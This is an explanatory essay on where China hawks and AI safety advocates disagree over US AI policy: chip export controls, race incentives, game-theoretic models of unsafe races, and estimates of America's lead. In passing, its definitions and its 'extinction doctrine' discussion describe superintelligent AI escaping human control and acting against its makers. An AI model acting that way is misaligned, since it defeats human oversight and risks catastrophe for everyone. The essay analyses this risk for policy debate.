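# Where China Hawks and AI Safety Advocates Disagree on AI Policy

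## Who the China hawks and the AI safety advocates are, and what they agree on

"China hawk" and "AI safety advocate" are loose labels for two groups that have shaped American policy on artificial intelligence since the early 2020s. A China hawk thinks US policy should mainly aim to keep China from gaining power at America's expense. An AI safety advocate wants above all to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, whoever builds it. For several years, these aims led both groups to support US limits on the sale of advanced computer chips to China, and they got much of what they wanted. They disagree on many other questions about AI.

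Their arguments use a handful of terms. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the best of these. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all of it. Loss of control, the outcome many safety advocates fear most, means AI systems acting against their makers' intentions in ways that people can no longer stop.

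### The people on each side

Many of the hawks who work on AI previously held national security jobs. Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. David Feith was the National Security Council's senior director for technology and now works at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Chris McGuire studies China and emerging technology at the Council on Foreign Relations. In Congress, members of both parties want tight limits on chip sales. They include Republicans Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, as well as Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons.

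The hawks fear that an authoritarian state will have the best AI. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), Feith argued that AI lets governments target individuals, both with precise strikes in war and by monitoring their voices, purchases and movements. In his view, the contest with China will settle whether constitutional limits bind that power. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House panel in April 2026 that giving China the best AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

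Safety advocates tend to come from research institutes and AI companies. Coefficient Giving, a foundation known until recently as Open Philanthropy, funds much of their work. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs the foundation, which concentrates on global catastrophic risks. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, which the foundation also funds, lists some of its other grantees: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the research organisation RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies Congress directly. Anthropic is the AI company most closely tied to this camp, since its founders were researchers who left OpenAI because they were alarmed by the pace of progress there. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues for chip controls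 in much the same terms as the hawks, and he isn't the only person who belongs to both camps.

### The beliefs they share

Both groups think AI will be strategically decisive. Jason Hausenloy (2025), an AI policy researcher, recounts that Jake Sullivan voiced both groups' fears in his last days as President Biden's national security adviser, warning that the next few years would determine whether AI leads to catastrophe and whether China or America prevails. The warning reflected ideas that, by Transformer's account, took hold among officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: AGI might come soon and suddenly, and whoever built it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

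A good deal rests on this belief. Someone who accepts it can justify large costs, such as lost sales for American companies and quarrels with allies, to affect who builds the most powerful systems and how. Someone who rejects it has much less reason to pay. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and officials who think like that have tended to favour selling more chips. (Whether Beijing is itself racing towards AGI is a separate and disputed matter.)

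The groups also agree that compute is the best lever. It attracts hawks because China has excellent engineers and plenty of electricity, and chips are the one important ingredient it clearly lacks. According to Feith, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best chips from China's Huawei, and Huawei will probably make only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) reports that Pottinger has called China's chip shortage the central bottleneck that keeps it from overtaking America in AI.

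Safety advocates also support export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad, but for a different reason. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay for people who work on compute policy, makes their case without assuming that China is an enemy. Safety work aims to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The essay argues that this risk rises as powerful AI spreads into more hands, and that export controls reduce it by slowing the spread of the chips that powerful AI needs.

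The essay concedes that its argument is weak on the question of who should control AI. People can agree that AI is safer when fewer actors control it and still disagree about which actors those should be. The essay is a reply to Zilan Qian, who objects to calling export controls "AI safety" because the label makes it harder for Americans to work with Chinese counterparts on the dangers both countries face. It argues that containment and engagement can go on together, especially if different institutions handle each, just as governments have tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on the safety of nuclear power. That is plausible, but the support for it is mostly the nuclear analogy and a few cases in which engagement succeeded while controls were in force. Support for chip controls among safety advocates is broad but not unanimous.

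In public, the safety groups often give the hawks' reasons for a policy instead of their own. When the Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a way to verify advanced chips' locations, it cited an estimated 140,000 chips that smugglers diverted to China in 2024, and their use in missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs.

The third shared concern is the security of the AI companies. Chip controls are less effective if a rival can take the finished model, either by stealing its weights or by distillation, in which a competitor sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Feith described distillation by Chinese labs as mass theft of intellectual property, and complained that the White House had acknowledged the problem in an April 2026 memo without acting on it. Anthropic has argued for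 both stricter export controls and stronger defences against Chinese theft, as Axios reported in *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. A hawk worries about losing the American lead, the time by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. A safety advocate worries that whoever takes a model's weights can run it without the safeguards its makers added, and would worry nearly as much if the thief were a criminal gang.

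### How the chip controls of October 2022 arose

The controls, the alliance's main achievement, came before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Biden's staff spent his first two years in office preparing them, and he had signed off by early 2022, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). The staff knew that they would have to press allies to go along and that companies such as Nvidia could lose sales. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* describes a breakfast early in the planning at which two White House officials, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, told Alan Estevez of the Commerce Department that they were planning something big and would need his help.

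They were planning to break with old policy. For years American officials had been content to keep China a generation or two behind in semiconductors. In September 2022 Sullivan announced that this was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

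The rules followed on 7 October. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explained them in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. A chip needed a licence if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data-exchange threshold covered chips that engineers link together in data centres to train large models, but excluded the powerful chips in game consoles. Officials told sellers to expect "a presumption of denial", so the licence requirement was in effect a ban. It also applied to foreign chipmakers that depended on American technology.

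Banning only chip sales might have backfired. At the time, Nvidia made about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, and critics pointed out that if it had to leave, its customers' money would go to Chinese designers, who could use it to catch up. Allen accepted the reasoning but thought the critics had considered only part of the plan. The October rules also cut off American chip-design software, the machines that make advanced chips, and the components China would need to build such machines. Chinese designers might gain Nvidia's customers, but they would struggle to get competitive chips made.

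The hawks want to keep American technology from the Chinese military. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives its armed forces access to the best commercial technology, so American officials no longer believed they could sell to Chinese companies without also supplying the military. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to a Chinese military university that builds supercomputers, but the university kept using them by buying through shell companies. A later CSIS article, *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, cites procurement records in which China's top nuclear weapons research institute repeatedly bought American graphics chips, a kind of chip also used for AI.

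The evidence for a safety motive is thinner, and most of it is biographical. Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He, Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, another White House technology adviser, belonged to a small group whose paths had crossed at CSET and in the White House science office. Transformer, drawing on WIRED's reporting, traces the key work on the controls to this group. It also attributes the policy partly to concern about AGI, but dates the wider alarm about AGI inside the administration to the period after ChatGPT's release, which came a month after the rules. Sullivan's speech doesn't mention AGI or loss of control. It lists AI among several computing technologies, a category it places next to biotechnology and clean energy, and its case for chip controls is about American advantage. The fairest reading is probably that a few officials with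 safety concerns helped to design a policy that the government adopted and defended for hawkish reasons.

The two motives can also lead to different versions of the same control. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests that Washington could stop selling chips to China altogether and still let Chinese companies rent computing power over the internet, with some monitoring for dangerous uses. This is attractive for safety because the chips stay where someone can watch them. Feith considers renting a loophole because it gives China most of the strategic benefit even though no chip crosses the border. The hawks prevailed in November 2026, when the administration barred China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy, as McGuire explains in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

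### Three kinds of race talk

Since the Trump administration's 2025 decisions on two Nvidia chips, it has no longer been safe to assume that anyone who talks of beating China in AI also wants to keep American chips out of Chinese hands. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the legal limits. It reversed itself in July, and in December it agreed to sales of the far more powerful H200 as well. Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them.

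Security hawks, who want to deny China the technology, were appalled. A group of security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to call the H20 decision "a strategic misstep", according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Mast went further and introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress at least 30 days to try to block any sale of H200-class chips to China, a process modeled on the arms sales law, and would ban sales of more powerful chips. The Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 2 in January 2026. The hawks were alarmed partly because the government's own terms for H200 sales would have let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 of the chips, which Khawam puts at roughly twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026.

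The export-promotion camp also wants to beat China, by having the world run on American chips and models. Its best-known figures are Jensen Huang, who lobbied for chip sales to China as Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, who made the case for them as White House AI czar. Sacks argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than pushing China to make its own. Lutnick said the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

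People most often mistake this camp for hawks, and Sacks is an example. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he cited the competition as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which in his view had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. This is the race argument, that slowing or regulating American AI lets China win, and it sounds hawkish. But on chips, Sacks opposed the people who take the Chinese threat most seriously. When a social media post a year later described Mast's bill as an assault on the president's authority, he replied, "Correct."

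Feith replies to Sacks that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American export controls pushing it to. He concludes that Beijing would try to make its own chips whatever Washington sold, and that selling would only subsidise the attempt. Events since then haven't fit either camp's expectations very well. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and then held back approval for large imports of the H200, so by November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Beijing was refusing chips rather than becoming addicted to them, and the flood of chips that the hawks had feared didn't arrive through legal sales either. But McGuire thinks the refusals are almost certainly a bargaining tactic, and large Chinese internet companies did each obtain about 10,000 H200s.

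Populist nationalists distrust both Beijing and the AI companies. Hausenloy counts Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson among them, and describes the group as a mixture of religious conservatives, who object to building "machine gods", and workers who remember what globalisation did to manufacturing towns. Many of them also dislike the idea of a new cold war. Carlson has asked on Joe Rogan's podcast why people shouldn't "just blow up the data centers". Doing so would destroy the advantage Feith wants to protect, so it makes little sense to group the two men together as China hawks. On chips, though, populists and security hawks can be allies. In August 2026, American Compass, which Hausenloy treats as a voice for these workers, joined two other conservative organisations to demand that House leaders pass Mast's bill and two related ones, despite opposition from the White House and the technology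 industry, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*.

Hausenloy divides the security hawks into those who mainly want to accelerate America and those who mainly want to obstruct China, and suggests that officials lean more towards obstruction the more danger they see in AI itself. If that's right, safety advocates will find it easiest to work with hawks who already share some of their fears. Hawks who mainly want to accelerate America may vote for the same chip bill as safety advocates but oppose nearly everything else on the safety agenda.

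The dispute over chip exports was still unresolved in early December 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in November that the proper restrictions were in place (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). McGuire expected Congress to disagree and to pass three measures by the end of the year, including a version of Mast's bill that would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Security hawks and safety advocates are mostly on the same side of this dispute. They disagree about how fast America should build AI, whether the government should oversee large training runs at home, whether to sell chips to the Gulf states, and whether federal law should override state safety laws. They also disagree about what to do about open-weight models, whether the government should run its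 own AGI project, whether to pause or prohibit superintelligence, and whether anyone could verify an agreement with Beijing.

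## Keeping a lead and reducing risk: why the two goals rank policies differently

China hawks have a relative goal, which is for America to be as far ahead of China as possible. In the subject line of its January 2025 *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, promised "Big Ideas To Ensure America Wins" the AGI competition with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

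Safety advocates have an absolute goal, which is a low chance of catastrophe no matter who builds the system. In 2023 hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement, which Rendall and colleagues also quote, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it doesn't mention any country. Keeping a lead is a relative goal, because only one country can be ahead and whatever America gains, China loses. But both countries can avoid a catastrophe, and both would suffer from one.

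Suppose America and China each take six months longer to build superintelligence. The delay doesn't help the hawk, because America's lead stays the same, but it does help the safety advocate, because researchers have six more months to learn how to control the system before it exists.

Sorting policies by which country they slow helps explain where the two camps disagree. Chip controls and better defences against the theft of model weights slow only China and lengthen America's lead, and both camps usually support them. Rules that slow only America, such as compulsory testing before a company releases a model, shorten the lead. Safety advocates often want them anyway, though they have some reason to hesitate, since slowing America might let someone less careful take the lead. An agreement that slows both countries leaves the lead roughly unchanged, so hawks gain nothing from it and have to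 worry that China will cheat. Many safety advocates want such an agreement more than any other policy.

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, sorts its options in much the same way. The project is a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises its options in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Plan A is a deal with China that slows both countries. Plan B is to sabotage rival projects, which slows China. Plan C, "Burn the Lead", slows America, Plan D is to race, and Plan S shuts everything down. The group recommends Plan A, which does not advance the relative goal of keeping a lead.

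So only policies that slow China alone serve both goals, and some safety advocates have doubts even about those. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists export controls among its "low-confidence policies" and says opinions within the group vary. A longer lead would let America put more resources into safety without falling behind. But a country that expects to lose a race has a strong incentive to ask for a deal. If China is asking for one and Washington is reluctant, anything that improves Washington's position makes a deal less likely. The group is also unsure about securing data centres against foreign spies, because poor security, a little like transparency, lets each side see what the other is building. A hawk who isn't looking for a deal would share neither doubt.

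### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. "China is first" means China builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, so the two bad outcomes don't overlap.

| Policy | China is first | Catastrophe | America is first, no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Spend four months of an eight-month lead on safety | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| Use chip controls to add four months to the lead, then spend them on safety | 5% | 10% | 85% |

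Both sides prefer the chip controls. Someone who cared only about China would rate them equal to racing, and someone who cared only about catastrophe would rate them equal to spending the existing lead. Anyone who gives even a little weight to both outcomes ranks the controls first.

Without chip controls, the two goals rank the remaining policies differently. Racing and spending the existing lead each give a 75% chance of a good American outcome. Racing carries a 5% chance of a Chinese win and a 20% chance of catastrophe, while spending the lead carries a 15% chance of a Chinese win and a 10% chance of catastrophe. A person who wants to minimize expected harm will therefore race if they judge a Chinese win worse than a catastrophe, spend the lead if they judge a catastrophe worse, and be indifferent if they judge the two equally bad.

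Few people would say outright that a Chinese victory is worse than human extinction, although the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed nearly the same view about a Soviet victory. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warned that officials might reason the same way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

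Most hawks who want to race would probably dispute the numbers instead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", on which the first country to build superintelligence overpowers all others, and an "extinction doctrine", on which superintelligence escapes human control. Believers in either doctrine expect superintelligence to arrive soon and be overwhelmingly powerful, but they disagree about whether its makers can control it. Someone who thinks they can might put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 2% instead of 20%. Spending the lead could then lower the chance of catastrophe by at most two percentage points, while raising the chance of a Chinese victory by ten. That would be worthwhile only if a catastrophe were at least five times as bad as a Chinese victory. A hawk and a safety advocate can therefore have identical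 values and still rank these policies in opposite orders.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

The example assumes that racing is dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) tried to work out how that danger arises from the competitors' choices.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's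 success as bad as a disaster, which is the point of indifference in the worked example. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* with *n* teams. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because a careful team with many rivals will probably lose and so has less to give up by taking risks. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five.

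If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on Δ, the gap in capability between the top two. The runner-up can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, by a margin of more than Δ, and it will do this if it hates the prospect of the leader's success enough. The leader can maintain a safety level of up to Δ/*e* before that happens, so closely matched teams push each other towards no safety. With two teams and the same values of μ and *e*, knowing each other's capability raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, so the teams would be better off not knowing.

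There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. Adding teams then makes the race safer where capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team is less likely to win. It can also be safer for teams to know their rivals' capabilities too, when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot. But in the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

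In the formula Δ/*e*, a longer lead (Δ) allows more safety, as supporters of chip controls hope, but doubling the enmity (*e*) halves the safety that a given lead allows. A campaign for chip controls could lengthen America's lead while also convincing each country that the other's victory would be a disaster, and the added enmity might cancel the safety gained from the longer lead.

The model makes several simplifying assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmities above 1, so the model doesn't cover a hawk who would race given the worked example's numbers. Every team feels the same enmity, no team can slow another down, and some team always builds the AI. Teams also choose their safety levels once and can't adjust them as the race goes on. This last simplification may matter most for the result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises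 work by Fudenberg and Koh, who found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In a race that unfolds over time, knowing a rival's position can tempt a firm to cut corners, but it can also reassure the firm that its rival is holding back too.

### Whether a leader would spend its lead

Safety advocates who support chip controls often argue that a lead is valuable because it gives America time for safety work. A developer a year ahead of its rival can stop for a month to investigate an alarming test result without losing first place, which a developer only a week ahead can't do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in a June 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss. He wanted America to compete fiercely so that it could "cash in" part of its lead on extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, when AI systems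 would be rapidly improving themselves.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made a similar case in August 2026. It estimates the lead at about eight months and thinks much tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines would add several more months. American companies could then move computing power away from automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors. The companies could use that computing power for security and for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

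Critics object that no leader ever chooses to use its lead for safety work, because the people who work hardest to build a lead tend to be those who value it most. Suppose that, in the worked example, chip controls add four months to America's lead and America keeps them. The chance that China is first might fall to 2%, but the chance of catastrophe stays at 20%. The safety advocate has then helped to pass a policy that gives the hawk what he wanted but does nothing about the danger she fears. Rendall and colleagues raise this problem with Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumed that Washington would regard safety as an important goal. They point out that the Trump administration has said it is pursuing "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also doubt that China would let America pull further ahead without responding, since a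 state that fears permanent defeat may attack first.

The dominance doctrine gives a leader another reason to keep its full lead. As Amadori and colleagues explain, its supporters expect that once AI systems do most AI research, even a small lead will grow faster and faster until nobody can catch up. If that's right, each month of lead matters most during the burst of self-improvement, which is when Aschenbrenner wanted America to give up some of those months.

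In theory, though, a leading firm can choose to pause without a government forcing it to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which takes up Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow AI development, models two self-interested firms that choose how fast to go while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the pattern of behaviour it examines, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up.

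*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for countries. In its model, each of two states can either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. When they are nearly level, both race unless they think losing control would be extremely bad. A state that is well ahead may pause on its own, because it is likely to win anyway and has more to fear from a catastrophe than from its rival. The state that is behind may keep racing, since the leader's pause gives it a small chance to overtake.

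The leader's view of the danger drives these results. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states act on the risk they perceive, whatever the true risk is. The objection is therefore strong if the leading government thinks catastrophe is unlikely and much weaker if it is frightened. A safety advocate who helps hawks lengthen the lead is betting that whoever holds it will become frightened soon enough.

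Even a leader willing to use up its lead might find it too short. In an *80,000 Hours Podcast* interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), Kokotajlo argued for roughly a decade of slower, more open development, partly to allow time to solve alignment. The four months in the worked example are about a thirtieth of that.

It's also unclear who would use the lead over China for safety work. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader's safety depends on the gap between it and the runner-up. The closest rival of a leading American AI company is often another American company, and chip controls don't widen the gap between them. For the months gained over China to go into safety work, the American companies would have to agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them, and many hawks oppose that kind of regulation.

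## The argument for building AI as fast as possible

Hawks who oppose new rules for American AI companies usually rely on the race argument, that slowing American AI would let China win. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. China is racing to build AGI or superintelligence.
2. The first country to build it will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Safety rules would delay American companies long enough to cost America its lead.
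4. A Chinese victory would be worse than the extra risk that comes from hurrying.

If all four are true, America should build AI as fast as it can and leave safety rules for later. Politicians rarely spell out the whole argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

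### How companies and the White House have used the argument

Technology companies were using versions of this argument well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Transformer also cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

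In 2024 companies used the argument to oppose California's SB 1047, a safety bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models before releasing them. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for anything risky, so it's hard to tell how much the warnings about China mattered.

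President Trump made the race official policy. In January 2025 he ordered his staff to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and they published the AI Action Plan that July. Its first line says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, the plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster, discouraging states from regulating AI, and getting the government, especially the Defense Department, to buy AI faster. It also aims to get other countries to adopt American technology widely. OpenAI's comments to the officials drafting the plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

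Besides deregulating, the plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models. CAISI is also responsible for assessing what American systems can do and whether foreign ones create security vulnerabilities, according to NIST, the standards agency it belongs to.

### Whether China is racing to build AGI

American officials tend to describe the race as an established fact. At a Hudson Institute event in June 2026, Brian Mast called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, and Jim Banks called it a moral race that America must not lose (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). Two days earlier, Scott Bessent had said that America's "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. None of the three said in these remarks what China is racing towards.

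Beijing wants to lead the world in AI. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2018 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China must lead in core AI technologies.

But a country can want to lead in AI without racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of its national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on getting AI into every industry, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five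 years. The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably need.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, goes further. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's article isn't independent support for this, because its author drew much of it from a paper she wrote with him. Published plans are limited evidence of what a secretive government intends, but Beijing's behaviour fits them fairly well. In 2026 it was refusing H200 chips, which a government that expected the race to end within a few years would have had good reason to accept. The refusals are weaker evidence if they were a bargaining tactic, as Chris McGuire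 believes.

There is a stronger case that Chinese companies are racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. But they have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu raised around $2 billion through its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to it, and thinks a system must be able to act in the physical world.

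A hawk can retreat to a more modest premise, that China will stay close behind America whatever its present aims and could start racing at any time. This is much easier to defend, but it weakens the case for hurrying. If Chinese companies advance partly by copying American ones, then faster American progress also speeds up China, and slower American progress gives it less to copy. Talk of a race can also help to start one. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that the Action Plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. (Beijing's own warnings about AI have nonetheless grown stronger in 2026.)

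### Whether the first to build it would dominate

Rendall and colleagues describe how superintelligence might give one country a decisive advantage by cancelling out an enemy's nuclear weapons. It might locate the enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that the enemy could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. No experiment can settle this, but researchers can measure how long leads in today's AI last.

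The evidence so far goes against the hawks' argument. Abiri reports that in Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though America had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. One reason is that the same performance keeps getting cheaper. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model of a given ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Knowledge also spreads because developers publish the weights of many models and researchers change jobs.

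Past leads in chatbots, however, are weak evidence of how long a lead in automated AI research would last. People did most of the research during that period, and the dominance doctrine is about what happens once AI systems do it instead. A company could then keep its best model in-house and use it only to build the next one, which would give its rivals less to copy.

Believing in a decisive advantage is dangerous whether or not one is possible. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), the technology analyst Paul Triolo imagines Beijing concluding that American companies are close to building AGI with chips made in Taiwan. China might then move against the island when it otherwise wouldn't have. Anyone who believes in a decisive advantage should therefore weigh the risk of war against the benefits of racing.

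### How long the lead is, and what safety rules cost

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it was about eight months behind the best American models. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Using a method from research on school exams, CAISI gave every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score, and assumed that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two. It fitted these scores to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as good.

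DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics contest and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a software test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. A test can't show how far apart the leading models are when they all answer nearly everything correctly. The same problem affects some of Abiri's evidence, such as the 0.3-percentage-point gap that remained at the end of 2024 on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

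Several later estimates are lower. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. Such percentages don't convert directly into months, but a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

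The gap in hacking is much wider. In a British and American study, Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Four to eight months seems a reasonable estimate of the overall American lead. CAISI compared only models that the public could use, so the lead would be longer if American companies are holding back stronger models than Chinese companies are.

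A lead that short makes delay risky, but the safety laws states have considered would cause very little delay. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the most discussed safety bills of 2025, require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and protect whistleblowers. Developers must also test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

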